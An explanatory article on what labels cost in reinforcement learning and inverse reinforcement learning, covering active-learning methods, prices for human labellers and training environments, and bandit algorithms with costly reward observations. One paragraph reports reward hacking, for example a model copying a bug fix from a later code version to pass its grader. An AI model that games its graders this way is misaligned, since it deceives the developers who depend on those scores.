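# The cost of labels in reinforcement learning and inverse reinforcement learning, and how active learning reduces it

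## What counts as a label, and what active learning is

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act from numerical scores for its actions. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the learner observes an expert and infers the scores that would explain the expert's behaviour. Both depend on information from outside the learner, which can be expensive to get because somebody has to score the actions or an expert has to spend time demonstrating. Active learning is a family of methods that reduce this expense by letting the learner choose what to ask about.

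### A grid with one patch of mud

The standard description of such a task is a Markov decision process, which consists of states (the situations the agent can be in), actions, transition probabilities (where each action leads from each state) and a reward, which is a number for each action in each state. For example, suppose a robot moves on a grid of six squares, in two rows of three. The top row contains the start, a mud square and the goal, in that order, and the three squares below are dry. The states are the squares, the actions are moves to a neighbouring square, and every move succeeds. Reaching the goal earns 10 and ends the run, entering the mud earns −m, and all other moves earn 0.

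A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by a discount rate, here 0.9, once for every step before it, so that early rewards count for more. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state, and Q∗(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The robot has two sensible routes. The route through the mud takes two moves and returns −m + 0.9 × 10 = 9 − m. The dry route takes four moves and returns 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29, so the mud is better whenever m is below 1.71. If m is 3 and the robot goes through the mud anyway, its return is 6 instead of 7.29, and the difference of 1.29 is its regret.

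In reinforcement learning, the robot tries moves and observes rewards to find a policy with a high return. In IRL, the learner knows the map but not m, and sees an expert walk around the mud. If the expert never makes mistakes, m must be at least 1.71. It could still be 2 or 200, because the same behaviour usually fits many reward functions.

*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes two uses of IRL. The first is to learn the reward itself. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) mentions research into what motivates mice in a maze and what drivers prefer. The second is to learn an apprentice policy, the behaviour that the learner adopts after inferring a reward from the expert. In the Bayesian form of either task, the learner starts with a prior distribution over possible rewards and updates it with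 each demonstration. The updated distribution is the posterior, which gives the probability of each possible reward given the labels so far.

### Four kinds of label

A label is information that the learner requests from an outside source at a cost. Each request is a query, and the query cost, c, is the cost of one label.

The simplest kind of label is an observed reward, such as when a robot steps into mud and someone reports the damage. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of clinical trials, where the rewards are patient outcomes and measuring one requires an expensive medical test.

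An expert can also supply an action for a single state, or a demonstration that runs over many states. Bajgar and colleagues argue that a demonstration is more natural to ask for in driving, because a person can take the wheel in a simulator instead of naming the right action for one isolated traffic scene after another.

In a comparison, a judge (a person or a model) looks at two behaviours and picks the better one. Bajgar and colleagues expect a comparison to provide less information per query than a demonstration. However, comparisons suit tasks that people can assess but cannot easily perform, such as steering a robot arm with many joints.

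The last kind of label is a verified answer, such as the confirmed solution to a mathematics problem. A program can use it to score any number of a language model's attempts at that problem.

Many experiments put a simulated labeller in the person's place: a program that answers queries from a reward function the experimenters wrote themselves.

Real experts and judges make mistakes, so a learner needs a model of how their answers depend on the reward. For actions the usual choice is the Boltzmann-rational expert, who picks better actions more often but sometimes errs:

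P(a|s) = exp(β Q∗(s,a)) / Σ exp(β Q∗(s,a′)), where the sum runs over all actions a′ open in state s.

At β = 0 the expert acts at random, and as β grows its behaviour approaches the optimum. Suppose m is 1, so that the two moves from the start are worth 8 and 7.29. The expert then takes the mud, the better route, with probability 0.67 if β = 1 and 0.97 if β = 5. The expert makes fewer mistakes when the wrong choice would lose more value.

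For comparisons the usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. If R(A) and R(B) are the returns of two behaviours, then

P(judge prefers A to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))).

A judge who compares the two routes at m = 1 again prefers the mud with probability 0.67, because the judge's choice follows the Boltzmann formula with two options and β = 1. This probability depends only on the difference between the returns, so it would be the same for routes worth 108 and 107.29.

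In both models, an expert's errors depend only on the stakes. Neither model fits an expert with a fixed bad habit, such as always keeping to the left wall, so a learner that relies on either one will mistake the habit for a preference.

### How the learner picks its questions

Active learning is based on the hypothesis that a learning algorithm will do better with less training if it can choose its own data (Settles, 2009, *Active Learning Literature Survey*). In the most common setup, the learner has a large pool of unlabelled items and a label budget, which is the number or share of those items it can have labelled. It fits a model to the labels it has, scores each unlabelled item with a formula called the acquisition function, requests a label for the highest-scoring item, and refits the model. The baseline is random selection, which doesn't use what the model has learned so far.

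In two small demonstrations, Settles compares labelling 30 randomly selected examples with labelling 30 chosen by the learner. On 400 artificial points from two overlapping clusters, the classifier's accuracy was 0.7 with random selection and 0.9 with active selection. On real newsgroup posts about baseball or hockey, the accuracies were 0.73 and 0.81. A learner can also invent its queries instead of drawing them from a pool, but this worked poorly when Baum and Lang tried it on handwritten characters in 1992, because many of the images their program generated were hybrids with no recognisable symbol.

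The simplest acquisition function is uncertainty sampling, which selects the query whose answer is most uncertain under the current model. Uncertainty is usually measured by the entropy of the predicted answer, −Σ P(y|x) log P(y|x), summed over the possible answers y to query x. For yes-or-no questions, this selects the query whose predicted probability of "yes" is closest to one half.

Another approach trains several models, called an ensemble or committee, on the same labels and requests new labels where their predictions differ most. Settles reports that committees of two or three models have worked well in practice. One measure of disagreement is the average distance between each member's predicted probabilities and the committee's mean. A query scores zero on this measure if every member gives each of two possible answers a 50% probability, although uncertainty sampling would rank that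 query first.

Expected information gain makes the same distinction with a full posterior. *Optimal experimental design* (2024) traces the idea to a 1956 paper by the statistician Dennis Lindley, and *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) still starts from it as the quantity an experimenter should maximise. Write θ for the unknown reward, D for the labels so far and H for entropy. *Targeted Active Learning for Bayesian Decision-Making* (2021) gives two equivalent forms:

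EIG(x) = H[θ | D] − E[ H[θ | D, x, y] ], averaged over the answers y that the learner expects,

EIG(x) = H[y | x, D] − E[ H[y | x, θ] ], averaged over the rewards θ that the posterior allows.

The first form is the current uncertainty about the reward minus the average uncertainty about it after the answer. The second starts with how unpredictable the answer is, as uncertainty sampling does, and subtracts the part that would remain even if the learner knew the reward, because that part is noise the learner can't learn from.

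In the grid example, suppose m is equally likely to be 1 or 3, so the learner starts with one bit of uncertainty. It can ask an expert with β = 1 which way to go from the start. The expert takes the mud with probability 0.67 if m is 1 and 0.22 if m is 3, so the expected information gain is 0.16 bits. With a more careful expert (β = 5), the same question would yield 0.90 bits. The learner could instead ask about the dry square just below the goal. There, the expert with β = 1 steps up to the goal with probability 0.87 whatever m is, so the expected information gain is zero. Uncertainty sampling still gives this query a score of 0.56 bits, because the answer is somewhat unpredictable.

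The gain is never negative on average, as *Optimal experimental design* notes, although a single surprising answer can leave a learner less sure than before. The drawback is computation, because the learner has to maintain a posterior and consider each possible answer to each possible query.

### Ten questions or 667

The classic example of active learning is a search along a line. Suppose a corridor has 1,000 squares, and the reward is negative up to some point and positive from there on. The last square is known to be positive, so the first positive square could be any of the 1,000. Each query reveals the sign of the reward on one square. A learner that always queries the middle of the remaining stretch halves the candidates each time and finds the first positive square in at most ten queries. A learner that picks squares at random has to query both squares on either side of the change,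 which takes about 667 queries on average if it never repeats a square.

A middle course is for the learner to go through the squares in random order but skip any whose sign already follows from earlier answers. It then needs about 13 questions on average. Nearly all of the saving comes from skipping questions whose answers the learner can work out, and very little from choosing carefully which square to ask about next. Cohn, Atlas and Ladner proposed this rule for general classifiers in 1994. Dasgupta, in *Two faces of active learning*, calls such learners "mellow" and finds it surprising how well they do.

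The gap between the number of random labels and chosen labels needed widens as the problem grows. *Activized Learning* (Hanneke, 2011) shows that m points on a line need at most log₂(m) + 1 chosen labels. In Dasgupta's example, about 20 chosen labels do the job of a million random ones.

How far this carries over to other problems depends first on their shape. If only one of the 1,000 squares is positive, each negative answer removes a single candidate, and the search takes about 500 questions on average in any order. Hanneke treats the more general case, in which the positive stretch covers a share w of the line. The learner then needs on the order of 1/w labels to find one positive point before it can start halving.

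Noise also reduces the saving. Let ν be the error rate of the best available rule and ε the extra error the learner will accept. By the bounds that Dasgupta collects, the saving remains exponential while ν is small compared with ε. At finer precision, the number of labels grows as 1/ε² with or without active selection, and good selection only multiplies that number by roughly ν. If the best rule errs on one item in ten, active learning needs about a tenth of the labels that passive learning does, ignoring other constants. This is still a large reduction, but far smaller than going from a million labels to 20.

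Choosing which points to label can also make a learner less accurate. Dasgupta describes a learner whose first random labels happen to miss a small cluster of the data. It then requests labels only near a boundary that lies away from the cluster, and settles on a rule with 5% error where 2.5% was possible. More labels don't help, because none come from the cluster. The learner can avoid this by keeping every rule that fits the labels so far, instead of only the best one. Settles lists published cases in which active selection needed more labels than random selection, or did much worse when the learner had to choose points in batches. He adds that most reported results are favourable, perhaps partly because of publication bias.

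### When decisions come in sequence

A classifier can request a label for any item in its pool, but an agent may have to travel to a state before anyone can label it. The cost of an observation then depends on where the agent already is, as Lopes and Montesano (2014) point out in *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents*. In Krueger and colleagues' setting, the agent can pay to observe the reward only for the action it is taking.

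In the corridor, a robot that starts at the left end and searches by halving needs ten labels but walks about 1,000 steps, first to the middle and then back and forth. A robot that walks from the left end and asks for a label at every square until the sign changes needs about 500 labels and about 500 steps. If a step costs as much as a label, the two plans cost about the same in total.

An agent's actions also determine which data it collects later. If the robot on the grid wrongly estimates the penalty for mud at 5, it will always take the dry route and never collect the observation that would correct the estimate. A poorly chosen label request in classification wastes one label, whereas a poorly chosen move can cut the agent off from a whole region. For example, the grid that Bajgar and colleagues use to illustrate their method contains a "jail" square that an agent can enter but never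 leave.

The largest difference is the aim. Krueger and colleagues want an agent that earns a high total reward after query costs are subtracted, and it doesn't need to learn the whole reward function to do that. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) illustrates this with two small decision processes. In both, the agent knows where every action leads but not what reward it earns, and only one state offers a choice. In "Late Fork" the choice comes at the end. The agent passes through all the earlier states whatever it does, so their rewards cannot affect its decision, and it should query only at the fork. In "Early Fork" the choice comes first, so every later reward counts towards the total for one branch or the other, and the agent should query everywhere.

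The same holds for the mud. Once m is known to lie between 2 and 5, the dry route is certain to be best. Another label on the mud would still have a positive expected information gain about m, but it could not change any move, so it has no value if the goal is only a good policy.

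## What labels cost in practice

Theories of paying for labels usually work with a single number, the query cost c. In practice that number is a sum. Someone has to run the system until it reaches the state in question, and bear the damage if the trial goes wrong. A labeller then spends time on an answer, at an hourly rate that depends on their expertise. The project may stand idle until the answer arrives, and because answers are noisy, the learner may have to buy the same one several times. For a query that n judges answer,

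c = running cost + expected harm + n × (time per answer × hourly rate) + cost of waiting.

This assumes that the noise comes from the judges, who can all look at the same recording. If it comes from the outcome itself, as when a patient recovers by luck, each repeat requires running the whole trial again, so n also multiplies the running cost and the expected harm.

### Running the system, and the damage it can do

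With robots, almost all of the cost can come from running them. In 2016 Sergey Levine and colleagues at Google reported training a grasping system on about 800,000 attempts, which took between six and 14 robot arms two months to collect. The labels themselves were nearly free, because the system could check automatically whether the gripper had picked something up.

Demonstrations take a person's time as well as the robot's. DROID, a dataset from 2024, contains about 76,000 robot demonstrations totaling 350 hours, an average of 17 seconds each. Yet 50 people at several institutions needed 12 months to collect it. The recorded time excludes moving the robot to a new room, arranging the objects and putting everything back for the next attempt.

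Thomas Moore and colleagues estimated in 2020 that the trials supporting new drugs in the United States cost a median of about $41,000 per patient. That figure covers treatment, staff and visits as well as measuring the outcome, so a trial that skipped some of the measurements would save only part of it.

The cost of harm is harder to estimate because harm is rare and varies widely in severity. In March 2006, six healthy volunteers at a London hospital needed intensive care after receiving the first doses of an experimental antibody, TGN1412. The estimate is simpler for a robot. If each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking a $20,000 arm, the expected damage is $20 per attempt, which is more than many human labels cost. Asking fewer questions about attempts the robot makes anyway does not reduce this damage. The robot has to make fewer of those attempts, which requires other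 methods.

For language models, running the system means building a place for the model to act and then paying for the computation. Palazzolo reports in *‘Reinforcement Learning Gym’ Startup, Buoyed by Labs’ Appetite For Training Data* that developers pay start-ups for copies of popular applications such as Salesforce and Excel. The industry calls such a copy an environment. A task pairs an instruction to the model with a grader, the program that scores the model's attempts.

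Barber and Denain collected prices for the research institute Epoch AI by interviewing 18 people at AI developers and at start-ups that build reinforcement learning environments. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee put a good copy of a complex product like Slack at around $300,000. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, and a few complicated software tasks cost as much as $20,000. A buyer who wants exclusive use pays four to five times as much.

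One environment can support hundreds of tasks, so a $300,000 copy of Slack used for 300 tasks adds $1,000 to the cost of each. Computation during training costs more than many of the tasks do. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by the start-up Mechanize of about $2,400 per task. A developer who saves money by buying a $200 task with a faulty grader may therefore waste twelve times the task's price on computation.

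### What people charge for an answer

The time a person needs for one label varies from seconds to hours. When Paul Christiano and colleagues had contractors compare short clips of simulated robots and video games in 2017, the average answer took three to five seconds. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese news site's report on professionals who train AI systems, describes much slower work. A copywriter whom the report calls Katya joined several hundred people inventing questions for a chatbot. For each question, they wrote an ideal answer and then a detailed list of criteria for judging other answers. One such task took several hours, and other workers then reviewed the result.

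Quick comparisons make very large datasets affordable. Meta reported in 2023 that it had collected about 1.4 million comparisons for its language model Llama 2. In 2022, OpenAI used a cheaper format for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in which labellers ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so ranking nine answers yields 36. These comparisons overlap, however, so 36 from one prompt are less informative than 36 from different prompts.

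Hourly pay also varies widely. The job board AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* gives a median of $50 an hour across 3,262 advertised rates on 5 December 2026, with typical rates from $35 to $150. For specialists, PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report from October of advertisements offering $400 an hour to civil rights attorneys, $170 to experts in condensed matter physics and up to $120 to software engineers.

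Expertise explains only part of the variation in pay, because rates also differ between platforms. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from AITraining.jobs, lists a median rate of $300 an hour on one platform and $24 on another for work in law, medicine and finance open to US residents. In a typical field, the best-paying platform offers a little over four times as much as the worst-paying one. These are advertised rates, and an AI developer that buys through a platform also pays the platform's margin.

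Brendan Foody runs Mercor, the company that hired Katya and supplies AI developers with expert labour. In Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, he argues that paying a poet $150 an hour to grade a chatbot's verse makes sense because the poet teaches the model once and the model then applies the lesson for billions of users. That reasoning works for a general chatbot, but not for a robot learning the habits of one household, because a single user has to bear the full price of every label.

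### Waiting and repeats

Many people working in parallel can label data quickly. At one minute each, 100,000 comparisons take 1,667 hours of work, which 100 judges can finish in about two working days. But parallel work conflicts with active learning, which needs the last answer to choose the next question. Collecting the same comparisons one at a time would take more than 200 working days. In practice, active learning selects questions in batches, which is faster but loses some of the benefit of choosing each question based on the previous answers.

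Some delays do not depend on the number of judges. A trial that measures five-year survival takes five years to produce its last label. The supply of labels can also stop without warning. Katya's project paused two days after she started and was cancelled within days.

Projects collect several labels for the same comparison because labellers disagree. OpenAI reported that the labellers for InstructGPT agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If every comparison has a right answer and each labeller finds it with probability p, independently of the others, then two labellers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², and 73% agreement corresponds to a p of about 0.84. A majority vote of three such labellers is right 93% of the time. Three labels therefore cost three times as much as one and reduce the error rate from about 16% to 7%.

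Close comparisons need many more judges. In the grid example, the judge who compared two routes with similar returns picked the better one with probability 0.67, and a majority vote needs more than 20 such judges to be right 95% of the time. Many acquisition functions in active learning favour queries near a boundary, which people often find hard, so the chosen labels can each take more repeats and more thinking time than random ones. When judges disagree because they want different things, repeating the query will not produce a right answer.

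Checking the labellers is a further cost. Barber and Denain's interviewees found it easier to recruit experts than to manage them and control the quality of their work. One wondered how a buyer can be sure that contractors aren't using language models. If no model has yet solved a task, a careful buyer may pay another annotator to attempt it without seeing the answer, to check that it can be solved.

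### What AI laboratories spend

Published estimates of spending on human data are large but rough, and they don't measure the same thing. *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (Lu, 2025) cites an estimate from *Time* magazine that each major AI laboratory spends about $1 billion a year on data made by people. It also cites a market research firm's estimate that the entire market for data collection and labelling was worth $3.77 billion in 2024. Four laboratories spending $1 billion each would exceed that, so either the market grew quickly or at least one of the estimates is off.

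OpenAI's own forecast was lower. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* gives $500 million for acquiring training data in the current year, later falling to $200 million a year. The forecast may leave out costs that the *Time* estimate includes, such as environments or OpenAI's staff.

Payments to workers are a better check because they exclude the middlemen's margins. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That is about $133 per contractor per day, or less than three hours' pay at the median advertised rate, which suggests that most of them work part-time. At this pace, Mercor alone would pay about $1.5 billion a year.

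Laboratories also pay for environments. In September 2025 the news site The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. Barber and Denain compare this with the roughly $19 billion that OpenAI was projected to spend on computing for research and development in 2026. The two figures are for different companies, but they suggest that labels and environments cost a laboratory much less than computing does. A small laboratory or a hospital that trains a modest model on expert labels may well spend more on labels than on computing.

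### What programs can score, and what still needs people

Automatic verifiers have reduced the cost of labels most in mathematics and programming, where a program can check a final answer or run code against tests. The people who write the task and its grader charge only once, however many attempts the model makes.

Suppose a task with an automatic grader costs $1,000 and the model attempts it 128 times. Each scored attempt then costs about $8. A person paid $50 an hour who needed ten minutes per attempt would cost about the same. But the person would have to be paid again for the next 128 attempts, whereas the grader would add only computing costs. The saving comes from reuse, so a task that the model attempts only a few times is cheaper to grade by hand.

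Most professional work has no such test. 凤凰网 reports that there is no objective way to tell whether a financial analysis or a piece of advertising copy is good, so AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write down criteria. Another language model, one form of AI judge, can then score answers against those criteria. This again means paying for each task instead of each answer, although a fallible model now applies the criteria.

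AI judges are also costly at a large scale. In *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation*, Fuxman, Chia and colleagues (2024) describe the cost and delay of running a language model over all of Google's ads as prohibitive. They removed duplicates, grouped similar ads into clusters, had the model review one ad per cluster and copied its verdict to the rest. This cut the number of model reviews, not human labels, more than a thousandfold, and the system found twice as many of the offending ads as a baseline without a language model.

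People still have to build and repair the graders. Models learn to get high scores without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model asked to fix a bug may look up the fix in a later version of the code. Barber and Denain's interviewees ranked resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment, and one founder said achieving it takes many rounds of checking. Graders can also miss poor work, because some programs that pass the same tests are much better designed than others.

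Other labels can't come from a program. For example, a doctor can't use a verifier to find out whether a patient will recover on an untested drug. In IRL, a model can predict what a particular person wants, but the prediction must still be checked against that person's own answers.

### A worked bill

A project might need 100,000 comparisons. At the low end of cost, a judge spends one minute on each and earns $50 an hour, the median advertised rate. At the high end, a specialist spends 30 minutes on each, perhaps to read two long legal analyses, and earns $150 an hour, the top of the typical range. The specialist's hourly rate is only three times as high, but each comparison takes 30 times as long, so each label costs 90 times as much.

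| | Quick comparison | Expert comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one answer | $0.83 | $75 |
| 100,000 comparisons, one judge each | $83,000 | $7.5 million |
| 100,000 comparisons, three judges each | $250,000 | $22.5 million |
| 50,000 comparisons, one judge each | $42,000 | $3.75 million |

Active selection can save money by reducing the number of queries. If it reaches the same result with half as many, it halves the payments to judges, including those for repeat judgments. It also reduces running costs if the project would otherwise produce new behaviour for each query, but not if the behaviours already exist in a pool, because that money has already been spent. The cost of the environment stays the same in either case.

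Building and testing a selection method also costs money. Suppose it takes an engineer four weeks at $120 an hour, for a total of $19,200. In the cheap version, where an answer costs less than a dollar, selection has to remove 23% of the labels to break even, so even a good method may not be worth the trouble. In the expensive version, where each answer costs $75, it has to remove only 256 of 100,000 comparisons, about a quarter of 1%, so even a weak method is worth trying.

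Active learning saves less money when the queries it selects are harder to answer. If it halves the number of queries but each takes 50% longer, the labeling cost falls by a quarter instead of half.

The project also needs labels for a test set, which active learning cannot select. The test set measures how accurate the finished model is, so it has to represent ordinary cases, and the simplest way to get such a set is to draw it at random. About 1,000 random labels are enough to measure accuracy to within three percentage points. They cost $830 in the cheap version and $75,000 in the expensive one.

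### Selection in production

In August 2025, Google Research described the best-known industrial case, a system that trains language models to recognise ads that break Google's safety rules. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (joejoe1313, 2025) explains the process. A language model first labels a large pool of ads, with few or no examples to guide it. The system then groups the ads into clusters and looks for places where ads marked as violations lie close to ads marked as harmless. Human experts label only these cases. The developers retrain the model on the experts' labels and repeat the process until the model stops improving or agrees with the experts about as well as the experts agree with each other.

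Agreement here means Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance: κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). The correction matters because almost all ads are harmless. Two raters who each mark 95% of ads as harmless at random will agree on about 90.5% of them. Two raters who mark ads as harmless at the same rate but agree on 95% of them therefore have a kappa of only 0.47.

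In Google's experiments, 250 to 450 expert labels, gathered over five or six rounds, replaced about 100,000 labels from crowd workers, a 200- to 400-fold reduction. The larger of two models then agreed with the experts 55 to 65% better, as measured by kappa, while the smaller one did not improve. The "10,000x" in the headline refers to larger models in Google's production systems, for which the company published no comparable experiment.

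Not all of this saving comes from choosing the right ads to label. Crowd workers supplied the 100,000 labels and experts supplied the few hundred, so the labels differed in quality as well as in how they were selected. Google did not report a test using expert labels on a few hundred random ads, which would have separated the two effects. Expert labels also cost more. If each costs 90 times as much as a crowd worker's, as in the worked bill, a 200-fold cut in labels only slightly more than halves the payments to labellers.

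The case is also supervised classification, not reinforcement learning or IRL, because the ads are in a pool and an expert can look up each answer in the rules. It shows that a large company finds label selection worth using, but it doesn't show how many labels an agent would save if it had to reach a state before asking about it.

Other documented uses have the same limitation. Kumar, Xi and colleagues (2026), also at Google, look for ads that become offensive only next to a particular search query. Because such cases are rare and expensive for people to label, they search for borderline examples and use a stronger model to generate pseudo-labels. The chip maker NVIDIA uses active learning to pick driving images for people to label. According to NVIDIA's *What Is Active Learning?*, the images picked this way in its tests raised precision three times as much as manually picked images for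 pedestrian detection, and 4.4 times as much for bicycle detection. These figures don't show how much better the method is than random selection.

Evans, Pathak and colleagues wrote in *Bad Students Make Great Teachers* (2023) that active learning was still not widely used in large-scale training, because no single method had been shown to work across models and tasks, scale to large datasets, and save more computation than the selection uses. They were concerned with the computation used to train on existing data, which can matter to a developer even when labels are free.

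Choosing tasks by how often the model solves them is the closest thing to active selection in the reinforcement learning of language models, and it has the same purpose. Common training methods compare several attempts at one task, so the model learns nothing from a task that it always or never solves. Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore want tasks that the model solves at least 2 or 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. At a 2% success rate, all 64 attempts still fail 27% of the time, and the computing spent on them is wasted. One interviewee suggested dropping a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. By then the developer has already paid for the task and its grader, so dropping it saves part of the $2,400 in computing but none of the price of the label.

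## When an agent should pay to see its reward

In the grid example, a label on the mud is worth buying only if the answer could change the robot's route and the better route would make up for the label's cost. Krueger and colleagues formalized this trade-off as active reinforcement learning, first presented at a workshop in 2016. At every step, the agent chooses an action and whether to pay c to see the reward for that action. It earns the reward either way, just as a treatment helps or harms a patient whether or not anyone pays for the test that would show it.

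Schulze and Evans give the example of a trial comparing two cheap treatments, in which doctors charge £5,000 to evaluate each additional patient. After 200 patients, the average difference between the treatments is tiny. Standard reinforcement learning can't be used to decide whether to continue the trial, because it doesn't include the price of an evaluation.

### The cost of telling two options apart

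The simplest version of the problem is a multi-armed bandit, a task with a single state and several actions. The actions are called arms, after the levers of slot machines, and each has an unknown average reward. Over n rounds, the regret including query costs is

Regret = E[ Σ (μ* − R_t + c·Q_t) ], summed over the rounds t = 1 to n,

where μ* is the average reward of the best arm, R_t is the reward earned in round t, and Q_t is 1 if the agent pays to see that reward and 0 if it doesn't.

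A rough calculation shows how large this regret has to be. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the averages of two arms differ by D. The average of N noisy rewards is typically off by about 1/√N, so the agent needs about 1/D² labels to tell the arms apart, which cost c/D². If it guesses instead, it may play the worse arm for all n rounds and lose nD. Buying labels is cheaper when D is large, and guessing is cheaper when D is small. The agent does worst when the two cost the same:

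c/D² = nD, which gives D = (c/n)^(1/3) and a regret of about c^(1/3) × n^(2/3).

If rewards are free to see, the agent loses only D each time it tries the worse arm. Trying it 1/D² times loses 1/D in total, and setting 1/D = nD gives a regret of about n^(1/2).

With a million rounds and c = 1, the hardest gap between arms is 0.01, and the agent's regret is about 10,000 whether it buys 10,000 labels or guesses. With free rewards, the hardest gap is 0.001 and the regret is about 1,000. The regret is lower because trying a nearly equal arm adds almost no regret when rewards are free, whereas a label costs c however close the arms are.

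*Bandits with Costly Reward Observations* (Tucker, Biddulph et al., 2023) proves that any algorithm's worst-case regret is at least of the order c^(1/3) × n^(2/3). The proof considers a set of coins that are all fair except one, which is slightly biased. An agent can't find the biased coin unless it pays for many flips, and the cost of those flips is already of this order.

The agent buys about (n/c)^(2/3) labels, so if labels become eight times as expensive, it should buy a quarter as many, and its regret only doubles. At c = 1, the share of rounds that need a label falls from 10% in a task of 1,000 rounds to 1% in a task of a million. At a million rounds, a label that costs less than 0.001 is practically free, because paying for labels then adds less regret than the 1,000 the agent would have anyway.

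These figures leave out constants, which can be large. To be 95% sure of never confusing two arms in a million rounds, an agent that follows Tucker and colleagues' analysis needs up to about 140/D² labels instead of 1/D². The difference below which it should stop trying to separate two arms then rises from 0.01 to about 0.05.

### Why ordinary exploration never asks

Standard exploration methods work well for choosing which arm to try, but they provide no way to decide when to pay to see its reward. Optimistic methods raise the estimate of every uncertain reward and treat the raised estimates as true. Thompson sampling does the same with a reward function drawn at random from the posterior. Either way, the agent plans as if it already knew the rewards, so it sees no benefit in paying for a query. As Schulze and Evans point out, an agent that uses these methods unchanged never queries and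 so never learns anything. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, also learns to stop querying, because any action is worth exactly the query cost c less with a query than without one.

An agent usually stops buying labels too early if it pays only when it calculates that one more label would improve its next choice by more than c. Suppose arm A is known to succeed half the time, while arm B has succeeded in four of the ten rounds the agent has seen. With a uniform prior, the agent now estimates B's success rate at 5/12, or 0.42. One more success would raise this to 0.46, still below A, so a single label can't change the agent's choice and its calculated value is zero. But there is a 27% chance that B is the better arm, and three successes in a row would change the agent's choice. With thousands of rounds left, finding out which arm is better could be well worth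 the price of the labels.

The agent therefore has to consider whole sequences of queries. For arms whose reward is either 0 or 1, a program can find the best plan exactly by working through every possible set of observations. But the number of cases grows as n^(2K) for K arms and n rounds, which is 10^16 for two arms and 10,000 rounds.

In a bandit, the best plan is for the agent to request all its labels at the start and then stop for good. If it skips a label, it enters the next round with the same information and one fewer round in which to use the label, so a label that wasn't worth requesting in this round can't be worth requesting in the next. The agent therefore only has to decide when to stop.

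### Rules for stopping

Krueger and colleagues propose the mind-changing cost heuristic. The agent estimates m, the number of labels it would take to raise the second-best arm to the level of the current best. It keeps paying as long as

c × m < α × (expected regret from committing to the current best arm now),

where α is a setting that makes the agent more or less willing to pay. Suppose it would take 50 labels at a price of 2 each, so that changing the agent's mind would cost 100. If 10,000 rounds remain and the agent expects to lose 0.02 per round by committing now, its expected regret is 200. With α = 1, it should keep buying.

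In tests with 10,000 rounds and query costs of 2 and 50, the heuristic never quite beat the best competing method, but it was more dependable across the two costs. Some of the competing methods didn't account for the query cost and did badly when it didn't suit them.

Tucker and colleagues compared the heuristic with rules of their own. The simplest fixes the number of labels in advance from n and c, which achieves the best possible growth rate but buys as many labels for an easy problem as for a hard one. Another rule buys a label if

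(rounds left) × (reduction in the upper bound on regret per round) ≥ c.

In tests with two arms, neither this rule nor the mind-changing heuristic was always better. The heuristic committed earlier, but much more often to the wrong arm. These mistakes hardly mattered when the arms were close or the task was short, but they mattered much more as the gap between the arms or the number of rounds grew.

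Their second rule also works when the situation changes from round to round, as in content moderation, where each message is different. The agent can skip the label for a familiar kind of message and request one for an unfamiliar kind, even late in the task. Tucker and colleagues tested this on records from Yahoo's front page, where the agent chose one of 20 articles for each reader over 1,000 rounds. At query costs of 0.01 and 0.1, their rule did as well as a regression model that had trained on all the data at no query cost. Fixing the number of labels in advance did poorly because the agent requested more than it needed. The experimenters assigned the query costs to reader responses already in the records, so the test provides little evidence about labels from human judges, who answer more slowly and less consistently.

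Some later methods use simpler signals to decide when to pay. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) describes an agent that pays for a comparison of two actions only when the two best actions have similar expected rewards. Similar estimates suggest that the agent is unsure which action is better, but also that choosing the worse one would lose little reward. In the calculation above, the closest arms are the ones that an agent should not pay to tell apart. The method has been tested only in preliminary experiments.

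*Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has the agent ask a person for help when its returns stop improving or get worse, with a fixed budget and a waiting period after each query. This rule is easy to compute, but an agent that improves steadily towards a mediocre policy would rarely ask for help.

A related choice arises when a language model's answers are expensive to verify. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) describes a program that can either generate another response and score it with a cheap reward model, or pay a verifier to check a response it already has. The program stops when a response passes. Suppose generating a response costs 1, verifying it costs 20, and one response in ten is correct. Verifying every response costs 210 on average. If the response the reward model scores highest out of ten is correct half the time, generating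 ten and verifying only that one costs 30 per attempt and 60 on average. The program has to learn how reliable the reward model is as it runs.

### Which states deserve a label

In a task with many states, the agent must also decide where to spend its labels. Krueger and colleagues give each action a in each state s its own limit on the number of queries:

N(s,a) = k × E × VOI / c.

Here E is the number of episodes left (an episode is one complete run of the task), and k controls how readily the agent queries. VOI, the value of information, is the expected gain in return per episode from knowing the reward for that action.

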